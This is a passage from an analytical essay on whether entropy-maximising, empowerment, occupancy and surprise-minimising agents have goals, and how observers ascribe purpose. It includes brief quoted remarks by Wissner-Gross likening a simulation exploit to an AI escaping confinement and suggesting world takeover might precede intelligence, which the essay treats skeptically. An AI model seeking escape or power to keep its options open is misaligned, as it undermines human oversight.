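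Some later work has reintroduced a standard of success. *Fractal AI* (Hernández Cerezo and Duran Ballester, 2018) was inspired by causal entropic forces but adds a reward. In its cart-and-pole example, the stated goal is to keep the ball at the tip of the pole as high as possible. It also distinguishes "alive" states, in which the controller can still affect what happens, from "dead" ones, in which it can't and the reward is zero. If the pole is about to fall to one side, the correct push leads both to more varied futures and to higher rewards. *Fractal AI* describes the balance between variety and reward as the key to any intelligent process.

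Dead states work much like absorbing walls. In *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022), a related proposal without a task reward, the cart and pole also reach an absorbing state when the cart hits a border or the pole leans by more than 36 degrees. In both cases the designers explicitly define which states end a future. This avoids Kappen's problem, but it also gives the system a lot of information about what to avoid.

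### Did the cart have a goal?

Wissner-Gross told Inside Science that his system "actually self-determines what its own objective is". In io9's *How Skynet Might Emerge From Simple Physics*, he said that the system passed animal intelligence tests "without assigning any explicit goals". He suggested that intelligence may emerge from the effort to control as many futures as possible, in which case trying to take over the world would come before intelligence.

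A commenter in the forum thread *[LINK] Causal Entropic Forces* answered that the rule is itself a utility function, with entropy as the quantity to maximise. This seems right, since the programmers chose that quantity, just as the programmers of a chess program choose checkmate as its goal. Legg and Hutter could describe the same arrangement by giving the cart a reward equal to its path entropy.

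Wissner-Gross's claim still has some merit, because the formula has no terms for poles or tubes and was supposed to work unchanged in four different scenes. Another commenter in the thread pointed out that a program that maximises almost any quantity will solve some problems. For example, a program that pushed everything to the left would solve any puzzle whose solution lay on the left, but it wouldn't balance a pole. If the published results hold up, path entropy is useful for more problems than most quantities are.

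Having many options helps with many goals, so keeping options open is an instrumental goal. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) treats it this way, using the cart and pole as an example of how an AI system could become better at maximising utility by maximising its future options. On this reading, Wissner-Gross and Freer turned what is normally a means into the only end, so the cart keeps its options open but has no further goal to use them for.

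This suggests that the rule would fail if the task in the tool puzzle were to keep the small disc inside the tube. The apparatus and physics would be the same, and a skilled animal could learn either task, but the rule would still free the disc.

The rule can also favour options that nobody needs. A driver who has to reach a hospital might have a choice between a motorway and local roads. The local roads have more junctions, so a rule that counts possible routes over the next ten minutes would favour them. With a longer horizon, the rule may well favour the motorway, because saving time leaves more options later in the day. But someone would have to choose the horizon that gives the sensible answer, and they would already need to know that answer to do so.

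Wissner-Gross told io9 about an earlier experiment with a simulated pogo stick, in which the system learned to "break" the simulation by pushing up and down in a particular way. He compared this to an AI trying to escape from confinement. A less dramatic explanation is that a fault in the program made extra futures available, and the rule could not exclude futures that depended on the fault.

#### Who called it a tool?

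A commenter in the thread also objected to the labels. They described the method as running a simulation, seeing where the discs end up, and only then naming them a hand, a tool and a piece of food. Those names make the result look like something an intelligent creature would want. The commenter added that a real creature's intelligence would lie at least as much in choosing which quantity to maximise as in maximising it.

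This criticism is partly unfair. Wissner-Gross and Freer based the puzzle on existing animal tests, and the tube and discs had to be the right sizes before the simulation began. The large disc also did move one object with another. The word "food" is harder to defend, because nothing in the simulation eats. A crow that gets food out of a tube swallows it, removing an object from the scene. The large disc only pushes the freed disc around, and the rule favours keeping that disc available.

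The puzzles were chosen in advance, and solving each one increases the number of things that can move freely. Success in them is therefore weak evidence that maximising future paths would solve puzzles in which the right answer is to close a door, finish a job or give something away.

The designers supplied the world model as well. To work out which push leads to more varied futures, a program must predict what would happen after each one. This program used the equations that governed the simulated scene, whereas a crow has to learn how objects roll and bounce. Wissner-Gross and Freer acknowledge that real agents would probably have to sample futures from models they had learned. On Chollet's definition, which measures how efficiently a system gains new skills, the disc would get little credit, because it learned nothing and its designers provided the physics.

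### Marcus, Davis and Ball

Gary Marcus, a psychologist, and Ernest Davis, an AI researcher, criticised the work in the New Yorker soon after it was published. The science writer Philip Ball (2013) had written a more favourable account, although he too noted that there was no real reason for the particles to obey the causal force and that the researchers "just imposed" it. Ball objected to the criticism, then partly withdrew his objection in *Stuck in the middle again* (2013).

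According to Ball, one of Marcus and Davis's objections was that the physics is made up. Real particles don't obviously move to wherever they will have the most possible futures. Ball replied that physicists often ask what would happen if a system followed some other rule, particularly in cosmology and string theory, and that this helps them learn which features of a theory matter. He also thought this rule was reasonable to try, because quantum electrodynamics already determines the paths of photons by a kind of sum over all possible paths, and other physicists had proposed that systems far from equilibrium produce entropy as fast as they can. He therefore disagreed with Davis, who thought the paper hardly belonged in a physics journal.

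Davis put much of the disagreement down to their different disciplines. Physicists might like a short equation that produces something resembling elementary intelligence. He and Marcus wanted theories that explain or compute as much as the best existing ones, and they cared "very little about parsimony". Ball accepted this.

Ball also accepted that Wissner-Gross had promised too much outside the paper. A promotional video for Entropica, the name of both the simulation software and a new company, showed real animals alongside the discs and said the program could make money by trading stocks without being told to. Ball wondered whether it had earned real money or had only done reasonably well in a simple market simulation. He still considered the paper itself modest and called it "an interesting bit of exploratory physics".

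Physics Today's *Simulated entropic force shows behavior analogous to intelligence* (2013) similarly called the models descriptive rather than explanatory and found no evidence that such a force exists. One possible answer is that evolution could produce the same behaviour without any new force. Wissner-Gross and Freer suggest that agents that keep more futures open would cope better with change and so might be more likely to survive. That is plausible for some animals, but the simulations don't test it because they include no reproduction or selection.

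A "what if" law can be informative even if nothing in nature obeys it, but Ball's defence works only if the imposed rule produces the behaviour. Kappen proved that an upright pole doesn't follow from state-independent noise and bouncing walls. Repeating the experiment with every wall rule written out, and then changing only those rules, would show how much of the balancing comes from path entropy and how much from the limits the programmers set.

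## Other agents that act without an assigned reward

Kappen's proof concerns one formula. Other researchers have built agents that raise or lower different entropy-like quantities. These agents often act in small simulated worlds with published rules, which makes it easier to trace the source of seemingly purposeful behaviour.

### Empowerment

Empowerment is the maximum amount of information that an agent's actions could carry to its own sensors at a later time. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, present it as something that many separate drives have in common. Someone who saves money, leads a gang or keeps their blood sugar steady gains some control over what happens next. The formula is

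empowerment = max I(A;S) = max [H(S) − H(S|A)]

Here A is a sequence of actions and S is what the agent will sense afterwards. H(S) is the entropy of what it might sense, and H(S|A) is the entropy that remains once the actions are known. The maximum is over all probability distributions the agent could use to choose its actions.

In an example from Salge and colleagues, an agent on an endless grid can move up, down, left or right. If it knows where it is and every move works, the four actions lead to four different positions, so its empowerment is 2 bits. Over two moves there are 16 possible sequences but only nine end positions, because some sequences, such as left then right and up then down, end in the same place. Without noise, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states within reach, here log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits. The agent works out how much it could affect from each nearby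 state and moves to the one where it could affect the most, but it doesn't have to use this influence.

Empowerment and path entropy differ when the environment is noisy. Suppose the grid has wind. On a gusty day, half of the agent's moves go in the direction it chose, and the rest go in one of the other three at random. In a storm, the wind alone determines the direction.

| Weather | Path entropy, one random move ahead | Empowerment |
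|---|---|---|
| Calm | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Gusty | 2 bits | 0.2 bits |
| Storm | 2 bits | 0 bits |

Path entropy includes variety from any cause, but empowerment includes only the variety that the agent controls. If the storm could also blow the agent diagonally, path entropy would rise to 3 bits. An agent that maximised path entropy would therefore head for the storm, like the boat that heads for rough water, while an agent that maximised empowerment would stay away.

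Designers still have to choose how many steps the agent looks ahead and which sensors count. Salge and colleagues tested empowerment in a simulated world of blocks that the agent could rearrange. They counted only the agent's final location, so it valued being able to reach different places. If they had counted only a thermometer reading, it would presumably have valued control over the temperature.

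### The maximum occupancy principle

The neuroscientist Rubén Moreno-Bote and his colleagues propose that agents act to make their future actions and states as varied as possible. They call this the maximum occupancy principle. In Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, the value of a state is

V = expected sum of γᵗ [α H(action | state) + β H(next state | state, action)]

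The sum runs over all future steps t. The weights α and β set how much each entropy counts, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count less. The paper proves that entropy is the only measure of occupancy that meets three conditions: unlikely paths add more than likely ones, the measure varies smoothly, and the occupancy of a path is the sum of the occupancies of its parts.

A dead agent can only stay dead. An action with a probability of 1 has an entropy of 0 bits, so the agent gains no more entropy. Dying needs no separate penalty, because the agent already loses all the entropy it could have gained later.

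For example, suppose an agent has to choose between two doors, and only the entropy of its actions counts (α = 1 and β = 0). The left door leads to a room where it has two possible actions at every step forever, which gives 1 bit per step. The right door leads to a room where it has eight possible actions once, which gives 3 bits, and then dies. If γ is 0.9, the left room is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10 bits. The agent still chooses partly at random, because an unpredictable choice adds entropy, but it goes left about 99% of the time. If γ is 0.5, the left room is worth only 2 bits, and the agent takes the fatal door about 59% of the time. It therefore avoids dead ends only if it gives enough weight to the future.

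Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues first tested the principle in a world of four rooms with food in a corner of each. Every step used one unit of energy, and an agent with no energy died. They compared the occupancy agent with a random walker and with a food-seeker that acted at random just often enough to live as long as the occupancy agent. Over 50,000 steps, the occupancy agent used all four rooms. When its energy was low, it stopped varying its route and headed for food. The food-seeker stayed mostly near one food source, and the random walker died before it had explored much.

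In a game of hide-and-seek, a "mouse" has a home that a "cat" cannot enter, and the only food is outside. The occupancy mouse often lures the cat into chasing it around an obstacle, which leaves the food unguarded. It runs clockwise about as often as anticlockwise, whereas a mouse that gets one point for every step it survives runs clockwise about 90% of the time. The program computed the clever-looking luring from exact knowledge of how the cat moves.

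The principle makes a cart and pole behave quite differently from Wissner-Gross and Freer's. The cart can push hard or gently in either direction or do nothing, and the run ends if the pole leans too far or the cart hits a border. Over an episode of 200,000 steps, the occupancy agent roams the track and swings the pole from side to side, which the paper calls "dancing". An agent rewarded for survival keeps the pole nearly upright, because that position is furthest from failure. An empowerment agent also keeps it nearly upright, because small pushes from this unstable position can lead to very different states. Agents that value their options therefore don't all balance the pole, because some use those options while others only preserve them.

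In another experiment, the agent can pull a lever to open or close a fence that confines a randomly moving pet. If β is 0, the fence is open about half the time, because pulling the lever is one more way for the agent to vary its actions. If β is 1, the pet's movements also count toward the variety the agent maximizes, so it leaves the fence open almost all the time, even though this means using the lever less. The paper calls this a basic form of altruism, which seems too strong, because the agent would do the same for a bouncing ball and would open the fence even if the pet were better off inside.

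The principle also works for more complicated bodies. A simulated four-legged robot learned to stand, walk, jump and spin without any reward. The only constraint was that a run ended if the robot's torso touched the ground or rose too high.

### Agents that seek the familiar

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, trained agents to do nearly the opposite. SMiRL stands for surprise minimizing reinforcement learning. (In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect reward.) The agent keeps a model of the states it has visited so far in an episode, and its reward for each new state is

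r = log p(new state)

Here p is the probability the model assigns to the new state. With logarithms to base 2, a state with a probability of 1/2 earns a reward of −1, and one with a probability of 1/16 earns −4. An agent that maximises this reward keeps the entropy of the states it visits low.

In a quiet world, such an agent could succeed by doing nothing. Berseth and colleagues therefore chose unstable worlds, which become more varied unless the agent acts. In Tetris, for instance, falling pieces pile up until the player completes rows and clears them. After 3,000 rounds of training, the SMiRL agent played almost perfectly and never lost, matching an agent rewarded for not losing. Two agents rewarded for novelty built increasingly varied piles, and their scores got worse. SMiRL agents also learned to dodge fireballs in the video game Doom, and a simulated humanoid learned to brace itself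 at the edge of a cliff.

Seeking familiar states wasn't enough for the humanoid to learn to walk well on a treadmill, or for another agent to escape its pursuers in a haunted house, where the doors to a safe room moved between episodes. Adding a reward for novelty helped in both cases. The second agent then accepted more surprise early in the episode to reach the safe room, where it could stay in predictable surroundings.

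Berseth and colleagues also estimated how stable each world was by comparing the entropies that a random agent, a novelty-seeking agent and SMiRL produced. Lower scores mean less stability. Tetris scored −10.4 and one Doom scenario −43.4, but the Atari game Berzerk scored +14.3. The researchers expected SMiRL to do poorly on most Atari games.

The researchers could also give the agent a target without changing the rule. Before play began, they filled its memory with pictures of a desired Tetris board, such as a checkerboard. This made that board familiar, so the agent arranged its pieces to resemble it, and the expectation served as a goal.

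### The dark room

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle extends a similar idea to all living things. The objection about the animal in a silent cave is known as the dark-room problem, since most animals don't look for a dark room and stay there. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses this objection as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher.

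Friston distinguishes H(s), the entropy of an agent's sensations, from H(s|m), its average surprise given its model m. Suppose an animal's model gives darkness a probability of 1/1,000 and each of eight forest scenes a probability of just under 1/8. In a dark room, its sensations never change, so H(s) is 0 bits, but each moment of darkness carries about 10 bits of surprise. In the forest, if the eight scenes are equally common, H(s) is 3 bits and the average surprise is also about 3 bits. The animal therefore reduces its surprise by leaving the room, even though its sensations become more varied. Cave animals stay in the dark because they have evolved models that fit caves.

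Thornton, the information theorist, worries that this reply makes the theory too flexible. If an agent can have any model, the claim that it avoids surprise seems true by definition. If it has no model, the theory predicts that it will go to the dark room. Friston accepts that his account contains a tautology and compares it to the one in natural selection, where organisms exist because they are fit and are fit because they exist.

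Sun and Firestone (2020) argue in *The Dark Room Problem* that hunger alone doesn't solve the problem, because someone lying in a dark room can predict their hunger. They quote the philosopher Colin Klein: "predicting hunger is not the same as being motivated by it". They agree that the theory can explain why people leave dark rooms if people predict that they won't linger there. But then it could also explain dancing by people's prediction that they won't stand still, and no behaviour could count against the theory.

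Seth, Millidge and colleagues reply in *Curious Inferences* that curiosity follows from the mathematics when an agent minimises free energy over a series of future steps. Such an agent resembles the one that explored the haunted house to find the safe room, except that the designers of that agent had to add a separate reward. Seth and colleagues also say that different versions of free energy predict different behaviour, so experiments could tell them apart. This partly answers the charge that the theory is empty. But curiosity alone doesn't explain why a hungry animal looks for food in particular.

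To explain that, supporters return to the idea that animals expect to have their needs met. Sun and Firestone, in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, call this a bias towards optimism. But we can call a prediction optimistic only if we know which outcomes are good for the animal. Evolution may supply such predictions without anyone choosing them, but they still amount to a preference ordering, much like the probabilities that Wentworth built from utilities.

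### Opposite signs

The occupancy mouse raises an entropy and the Tetris player lowers one, yet both seem to act with a purpose. The direction in which entropy changes therefore cannot define intelligence, because either direction would exclude one of them.

A defender of the entropy-reduction view can object that these are different entropies, since the mouse varies its actions while the Tetris player limits the states it visits. A hungry mouse also reaches the food from many starting points, so its outcome entropy is low. The objection is fair and supports Samengo's claim that reaching a goal narrows some outcome. But the observer has to pick out the right outcome, and that outcome isn't part of the mouse's rule.

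The Tetris experiment comes closer to a direct comparison, because SMiRL seeks familiar boards and its rivals seek new ones, although the rivals measure novelty against all their past experience and SMiRL measures it within one episode. Seeking familiarity works better in Tetris, but which approach works better depends on the environment. In a stable game, seeking novelty may work better, because a player has to make progress to see anything new, while a SMiRL agent can stay put.

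Neither rule produces much purposeful-looking behaviour in an undemanding world. In wide open space an occupancy agent walks at random, and in a quiet room a SMiRL agent has no reason to move. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues say that energy levels and states such as starvation are critical for interesting behaviour. Much of an agent's apparent purpose therefore comes from the hazards designers put into its world and from its ability to foresee them.

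### The hidden constraint

In *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, Kiefer (2025) argues that several of these theories involve making something as varied as possible within a constraint. Empowerment favours varied actions, but only if they are reliably linked to what the agent senses. In active inference, which applies the free energy principle to choosing actions, an agent keeps its beliefs and plans as open as possible, provided its observations still fit its model. Kiefer thinks the maximum occupancy principle has a hidden constraint too.

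In the occupancy simulations, death is a state with no entropy, but a real body's entropy rises after death as it decays and the boundary between it and its surroundings breaks down. Kiefer concludes that death "ought to be attractive" to an agent that maximises entropy, unless its designers have already separated it from its environment and given it a set of actions that it would lose by dying.

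This argument is more convincing when β is above 0, because the entropy of what happens next then counts. If β is 0, a corpse gains nothing from decaying, because it has no actions. But this reply assumes that someone has listed the agent's actions, which is the constraint Kiefer has in mind. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues report an experiment that supports a milder version of Kiefer's argument. When they made pushes on the cart unreliable in half of the track, agents with a higher β spent more time in that half, which could shorten their lives considerably.

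*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) compares an agent that has a stated constraint with one that has a hidden constraint. Each agent moves around a five-by-five grid with food sources in two opposite corners, and has to visit a corner to see whether there is food there. The active inference agent has a stated preference against running out of energy and no preference between other states. The occupancy agent has no stated preferences, but it can't gain any more entropy once its energy runs out.

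Both agents became less random as their energy fell. When their lifespans were similar, the occupancy agent travelled between the two food sources 13.3 times per 1,000 steps, and the active inference agent did so 3.8 times. Making the active inference agent's choices less random lengthened its life but reduced its range from the equivalent of about 15 equally used cells to about two. An empowerment agent also stayed near one food source, partly because it looked only five steps ahead and the other source was eight steps away.

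These results fit Kiefer's view that a hidden constraint can keep an agent alive much as a stated one does. They are weaker evidence about which theory better describes animals, since the occupancy agent's formula rewards the wider range it shows.

### One general goal or none

Like Wissner-Gross and Freer's cart, each of these agents has at least the goal of maximising the quantity its designers chose. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call occupancy an "intrinsic goal". But the agents have no named outcome to achieve, such as a full stomach or an upright pole.

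The occupancy agent's goal is still unusual because the agent gains from the unpredictability of its own choices, which makes its best policy partly random. In Legg and Hutter's model, the environment rewards what an agent does, so an agent never needs to act at random to get the highest score. An environment that receives only the occupancy agent's action can't calculate the reward, which also depends on how likely that action was. The goal-success view can include this agent only with a broader idea of reward than Legg and Hutter's.

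An animal can also behave as the mathematics of path entropy predicts without having path entropy as its goal. Mann and Garnett (2014), in *The entropic basis of collective behaviour*, imagine eight agents choosing between two doors. One door leads to four final options and the other to one, but nobody knows which is which. If every final option is equally likely for each agent, the chance that all eight choose the same door is about 17%, compared with 0.8% if each tossed a coin. The model therefore predicts that groups tend to stay together. Mann and Garnett suggest that evolution has produced social rules with this effect, and that the animals aren't trying to maximise entropy.

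The general goal of empowerment and occupancy agents is roughly to stay able to act, which is an instrumental goal much like the cart's. SMiRL agents instead aim to keep their circumstances familiar, which is also useful for many purposes. The two goals can conflict, for example in a quiet prison cell, where an agent's circumstances would stay familiar but it could do little.

An agent may also have to give up some of its ability to act in order to find out what to do. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, imagine a machine with an alarm that will ring once after an unknown delay or never ring. At the start, an agent must choose one of two permanent modes. The first reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, then turns off a display. The second leaves the display on and reveals nothing about the alarm. The display shows a digit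 that the agent can control and a colour that it can't, so leaving it on gives the agent one bit of empowerment whenever the display is due to change.

Every agent that maximises its average empowerment over the long run therefore keeps control of the digit on the display and never checks whether the alarm will ring. Someone deciding whether to evacuate a building would give up that control to find out. In a separate example from Viteri and colleagues, the best occupancy agents check a hidden fact only a third of the time.

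## How an observer decides that a behaviour has a goal

An empowerment agent's program specifies the quantity it maximises, but an observer who only watches the agent has to infer a goal from what it does, as we do with animals and other people. The cart in Wissner-Gross and Freer's simulation, for example, keeps its pole upright without being instructed to. The goal-success view needs an account of what would make it true, or at least reasonable, to say that the cart is trying to do this, because a system without a goal has nothing to succeed at.

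### Purpose as the correction of errors

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) try to define purpose without looking inside the object that has it. They consider only how an object changes its surroundings and how the surroundings change it. They call behaviour active if the object itself supplies the energy, so the flight of a thrown stone is not active. Active behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". They define a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation, in space or time, to something else.

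Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow call behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". They admit that "may be interpreted" is vague, but they think we cannot do without the idea of purpose. Someone who lifts a glass of water chooses to drink, and doesn't choose which muscles to contract. A target-seeking torpedo seems purposeful in the same way, but a clock doesn't, because it doesn't move towards a final condition. They also exclude the roulette wheel, as a device designed for purposelessness. This seems odd, because a wheel that kept stopping at the same number would be a costly failure, which suggests that its goal is to be unpredictable.

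"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) reserves the word "teleological" for behaviour controlled by negative feedback, in which the remaining error determines what the object does next. If a target-seeking torpedo points ten degrees to the left of a ship, it turns right, and it turns less as the error shrinks. This doesn't require the future to influence the present, since the torpedo responds to its current error and not to the hit that may follow.

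Feedback can also go wrong. A machine that chases a moving light may swing too far one way, then even further the other way, and eventually miss the light. Rosenblueth and colleagues compare this to patients with a diseased cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps to coordinate movement. When such a patient lifts a glass of water to drink, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth and the water spills, although the patient still has the goal of drinking. An observer can therefore recognise a failed attempt by looking for feedback, but not by looking only for a fall in outcome entropy.

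"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" also ranks purposeful behaviour by how much prediction it needs. An amoeba follows a source wherever it goes, while a cat runs towards the place where the mouse will be. Hitting a moving target with a stone means predicting two paths, the target's and the stone's. The paper suggests that other mammals can manage only low orders of prediction and that humans may be capable of much higher ones.

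### The compass needle

In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, the philosopher Richard Taylor (1950) thought these definitions were far too broad. He pointed out that a still object would show "behavior" if the things around it moved, because its position relative to them would change. He also noted that Rosenblueth and colleagues never define the "correlation" that an object is supposed to reach with its goal. In ordinary usage, two things are correlated if they stand in any mutual relationship, so almost any place where an object stops could count as its goal.

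Taylor's best-known example is the needle of a magnetic compass. If someone pushes it aside, it swings back past north, returns, and settles after a few smaller swings, as if it were correcting an error. Rosenblueth and Wiener replied the same year in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, complaining that Taylor seemed to object to nearly everything in the original paper. But according to *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (1990), they conceded his point about the needle. They classed its behaviour as passive, but said it seemed desirable to call its motion purposeful, with the resting position as the goal.

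This was probably a mistake, because it counts everything that settles down as having a goal. Perry (1917), in *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation*, had already considered a moving body that slows to a stop. The moment of rest stands out to us, but the body didn't move for the sake of that moment any more than for the sake of a later one.

*Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* proposes a stricter condition, that the device must compare what it senses with an internal reference value. In a room at 18°C, a thermostat set to 20°C turns the heating on and one set to 16°C doesn't, although both sense the same temperature. The condition excludes the compass needle, because the Earth's magnetic field alone fixes where it comes to rest. But to apply it, the observer has to look inside the device or try changing its settings.

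An observer can also test for a goal using behaviour alone, by putting an obstacle in the way. William James wrote that iron filings separated from a magnet by a card press against the card forever, whereas Romeo, separated from Juliet by a wall, climbs it. The researcher Gerd Sommerhoff noticed something similar in rats. A rat that has learned the way through a maze to food will swim there if an experimenter floods the maze, so it has evidently learned more than a series of steps.

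Rosenblueth and Wiener had a good reason to rely on behaviour. *The Things We Do* recounts how they imagined a car chasing a man to run him down, with either a person or an automatic mechanism steering. It makes very little difference to the man which of the two is steering.

The cart with the pole passes only some of these tests. It is active because the causal force supplies energy, and if the simulation works as published, the pole returns to the same position after a disturbance. But the rule contains no reference angle. On the stricter account, the cart therefore doesn't have the goal of keeping the pole upright, even if it reliably does so.

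### The thermostat and its observers

An observer takes what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance towards a system by treating it as having beliefs and desires and predicting that it will act on them. On this view, whether the system has a goal depends partly on how the observer relates to it.

The computer scientist Richard Sutton used this idea to fill a gap in McCarthy's definition. McCarthy called intelligence the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, but he didn't say which systems have goals. Sutton (2020), in *John McCarthy's definition of intelligence*, adds that a system achieves goals if an observer can understand it "more usefully" by looking at its outcomes than at its mechanisms. His test case is a thermostat. Matuschak explains in *Rich Sutton* that people living in a house do best to think of their thermostat as trying to keep a certain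 temperature, while a technician repairing it does better to think about its parts.

If so, the same thermostat has a goal for one person and none for another. The residents can still be wrong about it. If they think the thermostat is trying to keep the room at 20°C, they will expect the heating to come on when they open a window, and they can check whether it does. Having a goal also doesn't take much intelligence. On McCarthy's definition as Sutton completes it, the residents can accept that the thermostat has a goal and still say that it does almost no computation.

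The weak point in Sutton's addition is the word "usefully". A driver may find it useful to say that an old car doesn't want to start on cold mornings, because this is quicker than explaining what cold does to a battery. The addition provides no way to measure whether the driver has gained anything from this.

### When a goal shortens the description

In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky suggests a way to measure whether a goal is worth ascribing to a system. Suppose you want to send someone a complete record of what the system did. If you first tell them its goal and how capable it is, they can predict some of the record, so you can leave that part out. Ascribing the goal is worthwhile only if the whole message, including the description of the goal, becomes shorter.

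Counting the bits needed to specify a goal prevents an observer from inventing one after the fact. Suppose someone tosses a coin 30 times and gets a random-looking series of heads and tails. Listing the results would take 30 bits. An observer could claim that a hidden mind wanted exactly that series, but specifying what it wanted would also take 30 bits, and stating that the mind exists would take more, so the explanation would be longer than the list.

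Yudkowsky also requires that no better description avoids the need to talk about optimization. If a coin always lands heads, "the coin wants to land heads" would greatly shorten the record of its flips, but "the coin always lands heads" shortens it just as much without attributing a desire to the coin. Talk of goals is justified when we can disturb a system in more ways than we can follow in detail, yet can still predict a narrow final result.

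#### Pushing the pole

Suppose an observer pushes the pole from a different angle in each of 40 trials. Each time, the observer records which of 36 ten-degree sectors the pole ends up in, which takes 5.17 bits, and whether the cart first moved left or right, which takes 1 bit. The table gives invented but plausible lengths for four ways of describing the results if the pole always ends in the top sector.

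| Description | Length of the description | Bits still needed for the record | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 247 | 247 |
| The pole ends upright | 15 | 40 | 55 |
| The pole ends upright, and the cart first moves towards the side where it leans | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| The cart tries to keep the pole upright | 35 | 0 | 35 |

Describing the cart as having a goal works far better than no description, but a mechanical rule works better still. So far, the cart is like the coin. Pushing the pole from many angles rules out luck, but it doesn't show that the cart has a goal.

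The result can change if the observer varies the pushes and the conditions more. In a steady wind, the pole has to lean slightly into the wind to balance, so the rule about moving towards the lean sometimes gives the wrong answer. If the pole starts out hanging down, the cart has to swing it back and forth to build up height, and the rule doesn't help. Suppose each exception adds 10 bits to the mechanical description, bringing it to 45 bits. The description with a goal stays at 35 bits if the observer knows enough physics to work out which movements would help.

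A pole hanging from a fixed pivot comes to rest at the bottom no matter what angle someone pushes it from, so its outcome entropy is as low as that of the balanced pole. But this has a short explanation in terms of gravity and friction, which still holds when the wind blows.

The cart's behaviour also fits a second goal, which is to keep as many future states reachable as possible. Ordinary pushes can't show which goal the cart has, because it would recover in the same way under either. The observer could instead fit a narrow bracket at the top, so that an upright pole can hardly move. The cart should leave the pole in the bracket if its goal is to keep the pole upright, and keep it out if its goal is to keep more states reachable.

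An observer who doesn't know a system's goal has to use some of the evidence to find it. For example, suppose it takes 20 bits to say that the cart steers the pole towards some angle, and another 5.17 bits to name the sector. Each trial's outcome then takes 5.17 fewer bits to describe, so from the fifth trial the total saving exceeds the 25.17 bits used to describe the goal. Yudkowsky thinks that the evidence has to justify the goal, the system's ability and the assumption that there is an optimizer at all in this way.

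He stresses that these are rules about when to ascribe a goal, and that they depend on what the observer knows. A sufficiently powerful mind might not need to ascribe goals to humans, because it could model the regularities of our brains like the moving parts of a machine. That seems to imply that a person's goals would disappear if someone understood brains well enough. One could reply that such a mind would still miss something if it modelled only the parts. It could work out that a shopper will buy milk at the corner shop, but it would have to repeat the calculation to predict what she would do if the shop were closed. Someone who knows she wants milk can guess at once.

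### An alien machine

Yudkowsky also discusses a case in which an observer seems to recognise intelligence without identifying any goal. He imagines landing on an alien planet and finding a gleaming metal machine. Large currents flow through flexible superconducting cables, and dozens of gears turn together without jamming. He doesn't know what the machine is for, yet it seems obvious that something designed it. This is a problem for his own account, on which intelligence means hitting a small target, because it is unclear how anyone could see that the target is small without knowing what it is.

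His answer is that the observer can recognise solutions to smaller problems. Metal is hard and keeps its shape, which is useful for any goal that requires doing the same thing for a long time. Gears carry mechanical force from one place to another, which is useful whatever the force is used for. Most shapes chosen at random would jam or fly apart. Suppose a machine has 12 gears and each could have any of eight tooth sizes. If the sizes were picked at random, the chance that all 12 would match is 1 in 8¹¹, or about 1 in 8.6 billion. That is 33 bits of optimization power if machines are ranked only by whether their gears mesh.

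Making gears mesh and using durable metal are instrumental goals, so the observer doesn't need to know the machine's final purpose but still needs some idea of what is worth achieving. Yudkowsky doesn't claim that every possible mind would have these goals. A mind whose goals changed completely at every moment would have no use for metal, and no one could tell its work from the effects of dust or rain. The observer therefore has to expect aliens to have fairly stable goals. An observer with that expectation who sees aliens making cheesecakes in many places and on many days will conclude that they like cheesecake, while one who expects no order at all will have to attribute it to coincidence.

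Archaeologists do something similar in a hypothetical example from *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation*. They dig up an unknown object, find that it makes a flame when they handle it in a certain way, and may conclude that this was its purpose. The cybernetician Gordon Pask would call this a purpose "of" the object, which belongs to the observers' description. The purpose "for" the object is the one its maker had in mind, which could be different if, for instance, the object was a toy.

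#### Watches, bombs and beaches

One commenter warned that Yudkowsky had nearly restated the watchmaker argument, which infers a divine designer from the intricate structure of living things. Another replied that humans really are highly optimized, and that the argument's mistake is the conclusion that God did it. Others argued that natural selection also optimizes, without being intelligent. Evolution has produced meshing gears in the hind legs of young planthoppers, which use them to jump. The gears in the alien machine are therefore good evidence of optimization but weaker evidence of intelligence. An observer would need to know whether machines on that planet reproduce, because if they do, natural selection could have produced the gears.

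Another commenter objected that nobody can judge a design without guessing its function. A bomb's function is to fly apart, so if the gears were meant to transmit force by flying apart, holding together would be a sign of bad design. The objection is right about quality, but it is weaker against the claim that someone designed the machine. An unexploded bomb has a casing, a fuse and a trigger that have to work together until the right moment, so it also contains solutions to common problems. After the explosion, the fragments would be much harder to recognise.

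A third objection is that we recognise artefacts by knowing what nature produces. A visitor from space could hardly tell artificial beaches from natural ones by looking at the round grains of sand. A commenter gave the example of a salt crystal in the shape of a perfect dodecahedron, a solid with twelve faces. Its shape takes only a few words to describe. It would still be strong evidence of a designer, because salt naturally forms cubes, but someone who didn't know this might not notice anything unusual.

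This objection seems right but incomplete. Knowing about salt lets us judge how unlikely nature is to produce the crystal. But, as with optimization power, the evidence also depends on what a designer would be likely to produce, which is the subject of Yudkowsky's argument. Nature is also extremely unlikely to produce a heap of gravel in one exact arrangement, but no designer is especially likely to want that arrangement.

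### Intelligence as instrumental success

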